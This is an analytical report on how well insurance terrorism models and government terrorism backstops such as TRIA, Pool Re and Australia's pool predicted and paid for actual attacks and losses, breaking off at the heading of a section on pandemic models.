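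The deadliest attacks linked to al-Qaeda in Western Europe in the first decade after 2001 were the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which killed nearly 200 people, and the London transport bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 and injured more than 700. Neither is on Mitchell and Silke's list of the ten costliest terrorist attacks for insurers, although its sources run to 2006. The smallest loss on the list is $140 million in 2005 dollars, so London probably cost less. This limit is rough because the list has some wrong dates and covers only property damage and business interruption. It leaves out claims for deaths and injuries, which were the main harm in both cities.

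RMS counted no successful large attack in the United States by 2011. There had been smaller ones, such as the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base. In April 2013, two homemade bombs carried in backpacks killed three people at the Boston Marathon. The smallest bomb in RMS's model was a 600-pound car bomb, so the model did not cover attacks with bombs as small as those used in Boston.

In a 2011 review, RMS defined a "macro" attack as one capable of causing more than $1 billion of economic loss, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or "massively symbolic" damage. The Madrid and London attacks both meet this definition, though neither caused a large property loss. Elsewhere in the review, RMS used the term for any attack at least as severe as a car bomb. The choice of definition changes how many attacks the model counts as having predicted correctly or missed.

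### Did the near misses match the model?

RMS assumed an average of four planned attacks a year in the US and a failure rate of 80% to 90%, so between 0.4 and 0.8 attacks a year should succeed, or four to eight in a decade, but none did. If attacks were independent, the chance of a decade without a success would be about 2% at the lower rate and 1 in 3,000 at the higher one. The suppression factor would not explain this, because it reduces the rate only after a success. The security measures that followed September 11 might have reduced the rate, but they were already in place during the years whose plots RMS used to choose its average.

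In response, RMS said in the white paper that it had reanalyzed the plots of the decade after September 11 to allow for near misses, and that the resulting frequency "aligns closely" with the modeled one. It printed neither frequency, so readers can't tell how close the match was. RMS counted mainly plots that led to terrorism convictions, plus the few that the authorities failed to stop. There were 30 major plots with convictions. The 2011 review gives a count of nearly 40 attempted attacks and explains that RMS could also include a plot without a terrorism conviction if the trial revealed good grounds to believe the plot was real.

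According to RMS, the authorities failed to stop three major plotters in the US before Boston. Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in 2001, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried with one in his underwear in 2009, and Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010. All three bombs failed. Three unstopped plots in a decade are close to the low end of the model's range, which was four successes, but the model does badly if none of the failed bombs counts as a success. If each bomb had an even chance of working, the expected number of successes was one and a half, and there was a 1 in 8 chance that all three would fail.

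RMS also had to decide how likely each foiled plot was to escape detection, which in its method depends on the number of people in the plot. The method resembles Woo's estimates, in which the authorities stop 60% of three-person cells. At that rate, if all 30 plots had involved three people each, about 12 would have gone undetected, four times the actual number. Cells of seven or eight people would give the actual number. An analyst who counts a plotter's helpers as members of the cell will therefore get a much lower frequency of undetected plots than one who counts only the attackers.

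The modeler could thus adjust the result by choosing which plots were serious, how many people belonged to each and how likely the weapon was to work. Nothing suggests that RMS chose these values to force a match, but the comparison still depended on the model. RMS had set the number of planned attacks to approximate the observed number of plots, and it estimated the chance of detection by the same method in the model and in the reanalysis. If both calculations multiply similar plot counts by similar chances of success, they will agree even if those chances are wrong.

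RMS's European figures allow a less circular check. RMS counted an average of four large plots a year in Western Europe, also linked to al-Qaeda, and only the Madrid and London attacks had succeeded by mid-2011. Combined with the US figures, that makes roughly 80 plots and two successes, a failure rate of about 97%. RMS's assumed failure rate of 80% to 90% implies 8 to 16 successes. Even if eight were expected, the chance of two or fewer would be only about 1.4%. The plot counts are approximate and the assumed rate was for the US model, but the comparison suggests that the rate was too low for Western countries after 2001.

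RMS had supported that range with its knowledge of earlier terrorist campaigns and the confession of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. He claimed 7 successes and 32 abandoned plots, a failure rate of 82%. This is weak evidence for the later US rate because it relies on a prisoner's account of his own plots and includes the September 11 attacks.

RMS also wrote in the white paper that successful large attacks may happen only "once a generation, or less", or perhaps once in 25 years. The 2011 inputs imply a frequency at least ten times higher. Suppression could account for the difference only if each successful attack stopped further attacks for about two decades. Perhaps RMS had changed its inputs, or was describing only the costliest attacks.

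### Revisions after a quiet decade

AIR lowered its estimates in October 2011. Claims Journal's *AIR Worldwide Updates Terrorism Model for the U.S* reports that attacks in the new version were less frequent and less severe after experts reassessed the threat. Seaquist attributed the change to al-Qaeda's reduced ability to organize large attacks and to terrorists' growing use of simpler weapons. The announcement gave no percentages.

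AIR made this revision after the fact, so although it may have improved the model, the lower estimates can't show that the model was right about the previous ten years. AIR's explanation is consistent with a real fall in the threat, in which case the older version could have been correct when AIR released it. But the lower estimates are also consistent with the threat having been lower all along, in which case the revision corrected an error.

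A month earlier, Seaquist had written that ten years of experience validated the model's method, because the panel's estimates of the relative use of weapons, targets and locations agreed well with actual plots. About 60% of 32 cases involved explosives and 30% small arms. This supported the model's mix of attacks but didn't test their number, since a model with ten times too many attacks could still have the right proportions. AIR's experts also consulted a New York State study of 32 plots when they revised the model. If these were the same cases, they could not independently test the new version.

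RMS also changed its model. In 2010 it introduced a new way to estimate how many plots the authorities would stop, based on the size of terrorist cells and the complexity of their plans (Insurance Journal, 2010). Insurance Post's *15% drop in large-scale terror attacks prompts RMS model update* describes a later revision that reflected lower risks in London and seven other cities outside the US.

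RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) offered a leaked US intelligence presentation as another kind of validation. The presentation showed that much of the world's telecommunications traffic passes through the US and Europe, which supports RMS's view that Western governments can detect plots through terrorists' communications. An insurer cannot determine from this whether those governments will stop 80% of plots or 97%.

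### Why were the losses so low?

Counterterrorism explains part of the low losses. RMS counted more than 2,400 large attacks worldwide in the decade after September 11, with over 60% of the victims in Afghanistan and Iraq, where terrorists could obtain explosives and operate with less interference. But RMS's model already allowed for effective policing. Policing can explain why losses were lower than modeled only if it was more effective than RMS assumed, in which case the modeled frequency of successful attacks was too high.

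Luck also played a part. Reid, Abdulmutallab and Shahzad all got past the authorities, and a working bomb in any of the three cases could have changed the American record. The two airliner plots might have killed hundreds of people without necessarily causing a large property loss. Luck is a weaker explanation for why so few of some 80 plots in the US and Europe succeeded.

Attackers also chose targets with little insured property. In his 2005 paper for Congress, Woo argued that terrorists choose easier targets, and that better security at commercial buildings would shift attacks toward public transport. He expected this to reduce insurers' risk. The attacks in Madrid and London fit this pattern. But RMS's model assumed that terrorists try to cause as much loss as security allows. RMS called this conservative because attackers who chose less damaging plans would cause smaller losses. The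 assumption may therefore have contributed to an error in the projected size of losses as well as their frequency.

Modelers appear to have overstated the frequency of successful large attacks in the first decade, at least if RMS used the rates implied by its 2011 inputs. RMS described its average of four planned attacks as conservative, and AIR reduced its rates. There is much less evidence about the attacks that matter most to insurers. The record since 2001 is evidence against a model that projected several successes in a decade, but it can't show whether a truck bomb in a financial district is a 1-in-50-year or a 1-in-500-year event.

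Some economists had doubted from the start that the models could provide such rates. In the Cato Institute's *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (2005), Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan wrote that modelers had designed the models mainly to show insurers how much they could lose in a wide range of scenarios. The two economists considered the models poorly suited to estimating the likelihood of specific attacks, because governments keep much of the evidence secret and terrorists can change their plans.

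Mitchell and Silke propose running all three models on the same portfolio and comparing the results with actual losses, which they left to later research. They see little demand from insurers for a major overhaul, and suggest this is partly because few people in the market understand terrorism and partly because there have been few large losses since September 11.

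## Were the European attacks of 2015 to 2017 in the models?

Between November 2015 and August 2017, terrorists killed about 300 people in seven attacks in Paris, Brussels, Nice, Berlin, Manchester, London and Barcelona. Two of the three main terrorism models left out the types of attack involved, and neither covered most of these cities. But the attacks caused so little property damage that including them would hardly have changed the modeled property losses.

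### Missing attack types and missing cities

Mitchell and Silke list the attacks that each model could simulate. The smallest bombs in Verisk's Touchstone and RMS's model would probably need a vehicle to carry them.

| Type of attack | Where it happened, 2015–2017 | RMS | Touchstone | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | Paris | No | No | Yes |
| Vehicle driven into a crowd | Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona | No | No | Yes |
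| Knife attack | London | No | No | Yes |
| Bomb carried by a person | Paris, Brussels, Manchester | No | No | Yes |
| Large vehicle bomb | None of the seven | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RMS and Verisk knew of the threat from small bombs but left them out of their models because they thought them unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. In September 2014 RMS wrote that the risk of a large attack had been falling since 2007, but the risk of smaller attacks by individuals and homegrown militants remained high. According to a comment in CIR Magazine's *After Paris*, it would be hard to find an underwriter who had not envisaged such an attack in Europe.

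Touchstone had attack probabilities only for the United States, so it could not have included any of the seven attacks. London is the only one of the seven cities with attack probabilities in the 2012 RMS documents that Mitchell and Silke used. RMS listed possible targets in Paris, Brussels and Berlin, but none in Nice, Manchester or Barcelona. It added probabilities for Brussels in July 2018, more than two years after the bombings there.

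RMS may have filled some of these gaps between 2012 and 2018. In the announcement that added Brussels, RMS (2018) also raised the likelihood of "armed attack" relative to bombs in six countries, including Britain and France. It must therefore have had a category like this by then, and may already have had probabilities for France.

A modeler who chose the right category of attack could still badly misjudge its frequency. *A Risk Analysis Retrospective on the 2015 Paris Attacks* (Kelly, Asante and colleagues, 2016) put the yearly chance of a campaign of small-arms attacks in Paris at 1 in 80, assuming one serious attempt every four years and a 1 in 20 chance of success. RMS's own data suggest that small plots succeeded far more often. *Will a Clearer Picture Emerge for Terrorism Insurers?* (Folkman, 2017) reports 92 plots against the West linked to Syria and Iraq from 2013 through 2016, of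 which 38 led to attacks. With that success rate, the same calculation gives about 1 in 10 a year, although some of the 38 attacks may have been too minor to count.

RMS also expected the frequency of large attacks to be fairly stable. After the shootings at the magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, RMS's *Paris in the Winter* (2015) counted four successful "macro" attacks in North America and Western Europe since September 11, 2001, and argued that their frequency was less volatile than that of natural hazards. A constant rate of four attacks in 13 years would give about 0.8 more by August 2017. RMS's four included the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people, and by that standard there were at least seven more.

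### Many deaths, few property claims

Public loss figures are incomplete, and a dash in the table means that no reliable one is available.

| Attack | Deaths | Property damage | Insured loss | Wider economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, November 2015 | 130 | Limited | — | €750 million in tourism revenue |
| Brussels, March 2016 | 32 | About €9 million | About €141 million | About €200 million (airport only) |
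| Nice, July 2016 | At least 84 | No known claims | — | €300 million |
| Berlin, December 2016 | 12 | — | — | — |
| Manchester, May 2017 | 22 | — | — | — |
| London Bridge, June 2017 | 8 | Very little | — | At least £1.4 million |
| Barcelona, August 2017 | 14 | — | — | — |

The best figures are for Brussels. The Brussels Times' *Nearly €84 million paid to 2016 Brussels terror attacks victims* reports that Belgian insurers had paid €83.6 million by the end of 2024 and expected to pay another €57 million. Of the amount paid, €74.3 million (89%) was for physical and mental injuries. A Belgian minister had earlier estimated the cost of compensation and material damage at €322.7 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels attacks*. That is more than twice the roughly €141 million that insurers had paid or still expected to pay.

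The property loss was small, as AIR had predicted within two days of the bombings. Insurance Journal reported that AIR expected minimal damage to buildings and limited insured property losses, as in Paris four months earlier.

Attacks with guns, knives and vehicles can kill many people while doing little damage to buildings, and property policies do not pay for deaths. Pool Re's *Terrorism Frequency Report* (2019) found no evidence of any property claims from the attack in Nice. Two attacks in Manchester show that the number of deaths is a poor guide to the size of a property claim. The Irish Republican Army's 1996 bomb killed nobody but cost insurers £400 million, according to RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020). The 2017 bombing of a concert at the Manchester Arena, with a bomb carried in a backpack, killed 22 people.

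The wider losses came mostly from closures and customers staying away. Pool Re puts the total loss from the attack on Brussels Airport alone at about €200 million, including €3 million in property damage and €42 million in business interruption. Paris lost €750 million in tourism revenue over about a year, though Kelly and colleagues note that strikes and floods also hurt the French economy in 2016.

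### Borough Market behind the cordon

On the night of June 3, 2017, three attackers drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people in nearby Borough Market. The police closed the market for the investigation, and it did not reopen until June 14. Pool Re reports that the owners of 153 stalls could not reach their premises, and puts the losses at at least £1.4 million, or about £9,000 a stall.

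Very few of these businesses could recover their losses. An ordinary business interruption policy might exclude terrorism. The restaurant Arabica Bar & Kitchen had such a policy, and its insurer refused to pay, according to Restaurant Online's *Borough Market restaurant left with £50,000 bill following terrorist attack* (2017). Its owner kept paying all 39 employees while the restaurant was closed.

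A separate terrorism policy would usually not have helped either. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, could reinsure business interruption only when it followed physical damage to commercial property, and the attackers had damaged very little.

Some policies had wider terms, but Mondaq's *Terrorism Cover for Property Damage and BI Claims* reports that insurers delayed payment until the Treasury certified the attack as terrorism, which it did on June 28. Such a delay can matter a great deal to a small business. After the Manchester bombing, researchers working for Pool Re interviewed more than 50 businesses, and some said that a few days without access to their premises could ruin them. Others had believed they were insured and learned only afterwards that they weren't.

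The London Bridge attack would have produced almost no loss in Touchstone, even if Verisk had added the category and the city. According to Mitchell and Silke, Touchstone calculates business interruption from the damage to a building, so it would show no loss for a market that was closed but undamaged. Sunstone comes closer to what happened in Nice and London. For a truck driven into a crowd, it calculates losses from closure and injury but none from property damage. But once an insurer applied the terms of a typical British policy, which required damage, Sunstone's insured closure loss would also have been zero.

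Pool Re estimates that two-thirds of the Islamist attacks in Western Europe from mid-2014 would not have triggered property policies. Even among the attacks with firearms, half caused no property damage.

### Cover without damage

The requirement for damage came from the 1993 act under which the government guarantees Pool Re. The *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019*, which became law on February 12, 2019, extended the guarantee to any loss from business interruption in Great Britain that results from terrorism.

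Pool Re then began to reinsure two kinds of "non-damage business interruption". Denial of access applies when customers or staff cannot reach a business, for instance because of a police cordon. Loss of attraction applies when trade falls because people avoid the area after a nearby attack. The change came too late to cover the traders at Borough Market. According to the UK government's *Extension of Terrorism Reinsurance Fact Sheet* (2018), the government refused to compensate businesses for earlier attacks because doing so would undermine private insurance.

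Private insurers already sold some cover of this kind. Chris Parker of the insurer Beazley said in a July 2017 discussion, published as Intelligent Insurer's *Terrorism* (2017), that Beazley had sold more loss-of-attraction policies in the past year than in the previous five. Buyers included hotels, theaters and car rental firms, and the policies paid when profits fell below an agreed level. Beazley had to widen the terms after the Belgian government closed Brussels as a precaution, because the standard policy did not cover a shutdown without an attack.

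The new cover can work as intended. In November 2019 another attacker killed two people at London Bridge, and a restaurant group with a site in Borough Market lost £25,000 in revenue. Its terrorism policy paid, according to *Terrorism insurance pays out* by Howden, the group's broker.

Most small firms still would not benefit, because they don't buy terrorism insurance. Pool Re cited a take-up of about 10% in 2019, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association's *Terrorism Insurance Guide* (2022) gives less than 3%. Firms that do buy it may find the limits too low. IHS Markit's *Non-damage business interruption* examined seven attacks in North America and Europe and found that the authorities kept businesses out for five and a half days on average. The losses typically exceeded what policies covered, particularly because the closures lasted longer and affected a larger area than the policies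 allowed for.

Pool Re's reinsurance also still excludes bodily injury (Pool Re, 2024), although most of what insurers paid after the Brussels bombings was for injuries.

### Were the modelers right to leave these attacks out?

RMS built its model to find losses that could threaten an insurer's solvency, and none of these attacks caused a loss near that size. The 1996 Manchester bomb cost insurers about 285 times the estimated loss at Borough Market. Woo, the chief architect of RMS's model, said in the 2017 discussion that "micro" attacks cause so little insured loss that insurers could treat them as part of ordinary crime. He classed the Westminster attack of March 2017 and the London Bridge attack as micro.

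Pool Re's reinsurance purchases suggest that it also expected fairly small losses from closures. For the new cover, it bought £40 million of reinsurance that pays once losses pass £15 million, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re secures £40m non-damage business interruption retro cover*. Its main reinsurance program in 2017 was almost £2 billion, though the difference may also reflect how few businesses had bought the new cover.

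Critics answer that insurers and their customers need to know about more than solvency. Ed Butler, Pool Re's head of risk analysis, said in the same discussion that existing cover put "property over people". Laura Goldsworthy, an underwriter at Advent, warned that businesses would stop buying terrorism insurance if they thought it would not pay. After the Westminster attack, insurers had to search their records to find where they had sold cover for denial of access. Parker said few insurers modeled such losses. Mitchell and Silke add that small attacks matter most to primary insurers, which pay the first part of every loss, while reinsurers seldom pay for them.

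The modelers are right about property damage, but the small claims are much weaker evidence about losses from closures. Insurers paid little for closures partly because most policies excluded them and few businesses had bought wider cover. Parker thought insured losses could have been "enormous" if many companies had bought it. Kelly and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that an attack like the one in Paris would reduce French output by $12.5 billion over five years. If insurers had covered even a tenth of that, they would have paid roughly as much as they did for the 1993 London bomb. The estimate is a model result, and lost output differs from insurable income, but it shows why past claims are a poor guide to the cost of broader policies.

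The vendors have since changed their models but mostly kept this focus. RMS's 2018 update made armed attacks more likely relative to bombs but left the overall frequency of attacks unchanged in the countries the model already covered. Winnan's *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform* describes a newer model with a wider range of attacks, but its example of a "smaller" attack is still a car bomb. Verisk refined its estimates of blast damage.

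A model that predicts property damage perfectly can still leave out most of the harm. In Brussels, property damage was about 6% of what insurers expected to pay in total, and at the airport it was 1.5% of the estimated economic loss. Neither percentage includes a value for the 32 deaths. Woo made a related point about Manchester. The prime minister called the 2017 bombing, which killed 22 people, the worst attack in the city's history, in effect ranking those deaths above the £400 million of insured damage from an earlier attack. A property model would rank the earlier attack as worse.

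## What have government terrorism backstops paid?

The United States has promised since 2002 to pay part of insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, and so far it has paid nothing. Congress set up the program in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, after insurers stopped covering terrorism, and has renewed it four times. The act requires insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, but customers can refuse it. The government charges insurers no premium for this backstop.

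### How the US program would pay

The U.S. backstop covers an attack only if the Treasury secretary certifies it, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The act must have been violent or dangerous, caused damage in the United States, and been part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. The secretary cannot certify an act that caused less than $5 million in property and casualty losses.

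The Federal Insurance Office sets out the remaining terms for 2025. The government pays nothing unless insurers' total losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer also has a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for all the covered kinds of insurance, such as fire and workers' compensation, not just the part it charged for terrorism. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the loss and the insurer 20%. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays no more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles.

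An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums that lost $3 billion in a certified attack would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in all. The government would pay the other $1.6 billion. An insurer of the same size that lost $900 million would get nothing from the government.

The government would then recover its money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. If insurers' own payments are below a retention amount, which is $58.7 billion for 2026, Treasury must collect 140% of what it spent, or $2.24 billion in the example. Businesses that had declined terrorism cover would pay the surcharge too. If insurers' payments exceed the retention amount, Treasury can choose whether to recover its spending.

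Successive renewals have moved more of the risk to insurers. The original program had no minimum industry loss, but Congress introduced one of $50 million for 2006 and raised it in steps to $200 million by 2020. Congress also cut the federal share from 85% in 2014 to 80%.

### Why Boston did not count

There is no record of Treasury certifying any attack. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 2244 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), a cost estimate for a renewal bill, reported that no covered attack had occurred since 2002. That period includes the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. In June 2026 the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026) quoted Flood, who sponsored the latest renewal bill, as saying the program had never had to pay a claim.

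The $5 million minimum is the most likely reason Boston did not qualify. The bombs mainly hurt spectators and did little damage to buildings. Health and life insurance are not covered lines, so those insurers' payments for the dead and injured would not have counted toward the minimum. The number of certified attacks is therefore a poor measure of how often terrorists strike, although it is a reasonable measure of how often they cause large commercial insurance losses.

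### Why premiums are not projections

Treasury estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025, or $2.8 billion a year on average. Captives, the insurers that firms set up to cover their own risks, earned another $13.1 billion. The government has paid nothing and insurers' terrorism claims have been small, but this does not by itself show that the models overstated losses by tens of billions of dollars.

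But a premium also has to cover expenses and the cost of capital, so it is not a model's projection of losses. Suppose an insurer holds $100 million against an attack with a 1 in 200 chance each year. The expected loss is $0.5 million a year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk, the insurer needs another $5 million. Someone who read the $5.5 million premium as an expected loss would infer a 1 in 18 chance of attack. In practice the same capital can also support other risks, which lowers the charge, but the premium can still be several times the expected loss.

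Other features keep premiums below the full cost of the risk. Some insurers include terrorism cover at no extra charge. In North Dakota, Ohio and Washington, where state bodies provide all workers' compensation insurance, employers pay nothing extra for terrorism cover. Elsewhere, workers' compensation rates reflect the federal backstop, so they would probably be higher without it.

Insurers also seem to change how they divide premiums between terrorism and other perils for reasons unrelated to the threat. Terrorism premiums in the category "other liability" rose from $445 million in 2024 to $1.14 billion in 2025, while those for fire insurance fell by 47%. A change in the terrorism threat probably wouldn't explain both the rise and the fall.

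The 23 years without a large loss also don't show that the premiums were too high. CBO estimated that about $35 billion of the losses from September 11, in 2014 dollars, would have qualified for the program. One such attack since 2003 would have used more than half of the $64.1 billion, before any federal help.

### Projected and actual federal spending

CBO's estimates are a better basis for comparison because they are expected values and exclude the cost of capital. The table gives CBO's projections for three renewals.

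| Renewal | Years covered | Projected federal spending | Actual federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2006–2007 | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| 2007 | 2008–2014 | $7.7 billion | $0 |
| 2015 | 2015–2020 | $3.1 billion | $0 |

(The first and last projections are for the ten years after each renewal, since claims can take years to settle.)

CBO warned each time that the actual cost could be very different. PropertyCasualty360's *Feds See TRIA 10-Year Cost As $1.5 Billion* (2006) quotes CBO as saying there was "no reliable way to predict" terrorism losses in a given year.

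The zeros are more surprising if CBO assumed smaller attacks. Its three projections add up to $12.3 billion over 15 years. If an attack that led to federal payments would cost the government $15 billion on average, that total implies about 0.8 such attacks and a 44% chance of none. If the average were $5 billion, the total implies about 2.5 attacks and a 9% chance of none.

In 2014, CBO also published a figure very close to an average annual loss for US terrorism. It estimated the expected insured loss within the program's scope at about $2.1 billion a year, including $650 million from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. CBO talked to actuaries and reviewed the models that insurers use to set terrorism premiums, so the estimate depends indirectly on those models. The government's expected share was about $570 million a year, which left insurers with roughly $1.5 billion.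 Insurers' share is a little over half of the average yearly premium since 2003, which is consistent with premiums also covering expenses and capital.

No certified losses occurred from 2015 through 2025. At a constant $2.1 billion a year, they would have totaled $23 billion. The lack of losses is evidence mainly against frequent attacks costing a few billion dollars each. CBO assumed that attacks as costly as September 11 would happen very rarely, if at all, so most of the $1.45 billion a year for conventional attacks presumably came from smaller ones. If those cost $5 billion on average, one would occur about every three and a half years, and the chance of none in 11 years would be only 4%. At $20 billion each, one would occur about every 14 years, and the chance of none would be 45%.

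CBO's 2007 projection works out to $1.1 billion of federal spending a year, about twice its 2014 figure. The projection fell partly because insurers would pay a larger share under the 2014 bill. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* also reports that the agency's estimates of expected losses had fallen since 2007, as had those of some commercial modelers. These reductions, like AIR's in 2011, came after years without a major attack.

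Beider and Torregrosa (2020) report in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* that CBO expected the program to save the government money on average. Any savings would depend on the surcharges, which Treasury has never had to impose. CBO cautioned that after a very large attack, policymakers might hesitate to impose them on every business with commercial insurance, especially in a weak economy.

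### Newark and Ashburn

Because the program has made no payments, Treasury tests it with hypothetical attacks. It gives insurers the location, the number of deaths and injuries, and the pattern of damage, and asks what they would owe under their current policies. The 2025 exercise was set in Newark. The 2026 exercise, set in Ashburn, combined a physical attack on data centers with a cyberattack on the cloud services that depend on them.

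| Who would pay ($ billion) | Newark | Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, including captives | 0.92 | 5.63 |
| Private reinsurers | 0.31 | 4.10 |
| Federal government, before recoupment | 0.28 | 4.85 |
| Total | 1.52 | 14.58 |

(The Newark figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The exercise shows how the program's terms would divide a loss. In the Newark scenario, the larger US insurers would lose $560 million and receive no federal money, because none would lose more than its deductible. Captives would receive 98% of the federal payments. They collect only about 5% of the premiums in the covered lines, but a captive has few premiums and may cover a very valuable site, so its loss from a single attack can far exceed its deductible. In the Ashburn scenario, captives would receive 46% of the federal payments.

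About 88% of the Ashburn loss is cyber. Damage to buildings and injuries to workers account for only $1.6 billion, similar to the whole Newark loss. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of the cyber loss insurers expect their policies to cover. The Federal Insurance Office notes that policy exclusions may apply to catastrophic cyber losses, so an error about coverage alone could put the estimate off by billions of dollars.

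Both totals also omit losses at small insurers, which Treasury did not ask to take part, and liability claims, which insurers could not reasonably project. Ashburn's total is nine times Newark's, but without probabilities, this does not show that Ashburn contributes more to the average annual loss. If the Newark attack were ten times as likely as the Ashburn attack, it would contribute slightly more.

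### Bondi Beach and the pools abroad

Some foreign backstops have paid claims. Britain's Pool Re paid for damage from IRA bombs in the 1990s out of its own funds, without using its government guarantee. Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, a state body that insures terrorism along with floods and other extraordinary risks, paid claims after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. France's GAREAT and Germany's Extremus were set up after September 11, and attacks in both countries since then have mainly harmed people rather than buildings.

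The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), which runs Australia's terrorism pool, sells terrorism reinsurance to insurers, backed by a A$10 billion government guarantee. On December 14, 2025, terrorists attacked Bondi Beach in Sydney. Two days later the government declared the attack a terrorist incident. This canceled any terrorism exclusions in affected businesses' policies, according to the Australian Treasury's *Commonwealth overrules exclusion clauses for Bondi attack insurance claims* (2025).

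The declaration led to insurance claims but no payment from the pool. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance Catastrophe Resilience Report 2025–26* (2026) lists 38 claims totalling A$570,542 as of July 2026, with about three-quarters of that amount for commercial policies. Insurers bore the cost themselves because it was so low. Hailstorms in Queensland and New South Wales the month before had cost them A$2.2 billion.

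Six weeks after Bondi, someone tried to bomb a crowd in Perth. The government also declared this a terrorist incident, although ARPC's *Under the Cover* (2026) reports no injuries or property damage and expects no insured losses. Australia has made three declarations since 2003, the first after the 2014 siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney. Neither Bondi nor Perth could have qualified in the US, where the law sets a $5 million minimum. This difference in rules largely explains why Australia has more official declarations than the US since 2003, so the counts are a poor measure of which country suffered more terrorism.

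ARPC's *Annual Report 2024-25* lists terrorism premiums of A$413 million for the pool, up from A$404 million the year before. One year's premiums were over 700 times the cost of the Bondi claims, though the pool is meant to cover much larger attacks.

The pool's reserves are harder to compare with its terrorism risk because ARPC also runs a cyclone pool. In *ARPC details cyclone pool claims and insurer participation*, Libatique reports combined net assets of A$772 million after a year in which ARPC lost A$891 million, mostly because of Cyclone Alfred. The cyclone has therefore strained ARPC's finances far more than the terrorist attack that followed it.

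ARPC also buys private cover for its terrorism risk. Bolivar reports in *Brokers face new questions over rarely tested exclusion clause* that for 2026 it arranged A$2 billion of cover above a A$500 million deductible, with a lower limit and a higher deductible than before. It reduced its protection in the same financial year as two of the three declarations, which makes sense if it was considering the cost of the attacks rather than their number. ARPC charges insurers 16%, 5.3% or 2.6% of their premiums, depending on the postcode of the insured property. In July 2026 it moved 30 postcodes on the edges of growing cities from the lowest rate to the middle one because of new buildings, not a new estimate of the threat.

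### Was the US backstop necessary?

Supporters of the US program argue that the government's promise to help pay for losses leads insurers to offer terrorism cover, not that the program has paid for anything. The share of large businesses and property owners with terrorism cover rose from less than 30% in 2003 to about 60% in 2013. In its June 2026 report, Treasury concludes that private insurers still cannot absorb the risk alone, and that even a temporary lapse in the program could disrupt insurance markets and delay construction.

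The case is strongest for workers' compensation. State laws prohibit insurers from excluding terrorism, even nuclear and chemical attacks, from these policies, and the benefits have no overall limit. An insurer that finds the risk too large can only stop selling the insurance.

CBO was more skeptical, attributing the growth in cover partly to the program but also to a larger supply of insurance and changing views of the threat. It thought many insurers would have kept offering terrorism cover without federal help, though at higher prices and with lower limits. Free federal reinsurance also makes it hard for private reinsurers to compete. Because all commercial policyholders would share the surcharges, owners of high-risk buildings have less reason to move or improve their security. CBO examined two narrower options, covering only nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks or charging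 insurers a price based on risk. Britain already charges for its guarantee, and had recently raised the government's share of the premiums from 10% to 50%.

The program lapsed at the end of 2014, and Congress renewed it in January 2015, too soon for the lapse to test either side's view. CBO expected only modest short-term effects, because most policyholders would notice nothing until their policies came up for renewal during the year.

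If large attacks are rare, even a necessary backstop would go unused in most decades, so the lack of payments doesn't settle the dispute. The answer depends on how much cover private insurers would have sold without the backstop, and at what price. The best evidence that they would have sold little is their withdrawal after September 11, but that was a reaction to an enormous and unexpected loss. Private reinsurers have since taken on much more terrorism risk, except for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Most of the groups that wrote to Treasury in favor of renewal were insurers, brokers or large buyers of insurance, all of which benefit from free federal reinsurance.

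Congress has shown little interest in the narrower options. The program expires on December 31, 2027, and a House bill, H.R. 7128, would extend it through 2034 without changing how the program divides losses. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million in 2029. It would also give the Treasury secretary, who currently has no deadline for deciding whether to certify an attack, 30 days to announce a review and another 90 to finish it. The American Public Power Association reports that Treasury later obtained some flexibility in this timetable.

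One proposed amendment would have limited the extension to five years and raised the $200 million trigger. The House Financial Services Committee rejected all four proposed amendments and approved the bill 51 to 2, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 7128 Introduced* (2026). The House passed it 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, according to *US House Passes Bill to Reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). A similar Senate bill had 31 cosponsors after the House vote, and four senators had proposed it as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

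Insurers want a decision well before the program expires, because a one-year policy that begins after January 1, 2027, runs past the expiry date. An insurers' association told Treasury that its members would begin excluding terrorism from such policies.

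## What did pandemic models predict, and what did COVID-19 cost insurers?

COVID-19 gave pandemic modelers a chance to test their estimates, while no terrorist attack has yet been large enough to test those of terrorism modelers. Swiss Re had begun building its pandemic model in 2006, three years after the SARS outbreak and 14 years before COVID-19 struck. Most modelers had assumed that a pandemic would mainly cost life insurers, because of the deaths it caused. But about 90% of the COVID-19 losses that insurers reported in 2020 came from other kinds of insurance.

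### From a virus to a life insurance claim

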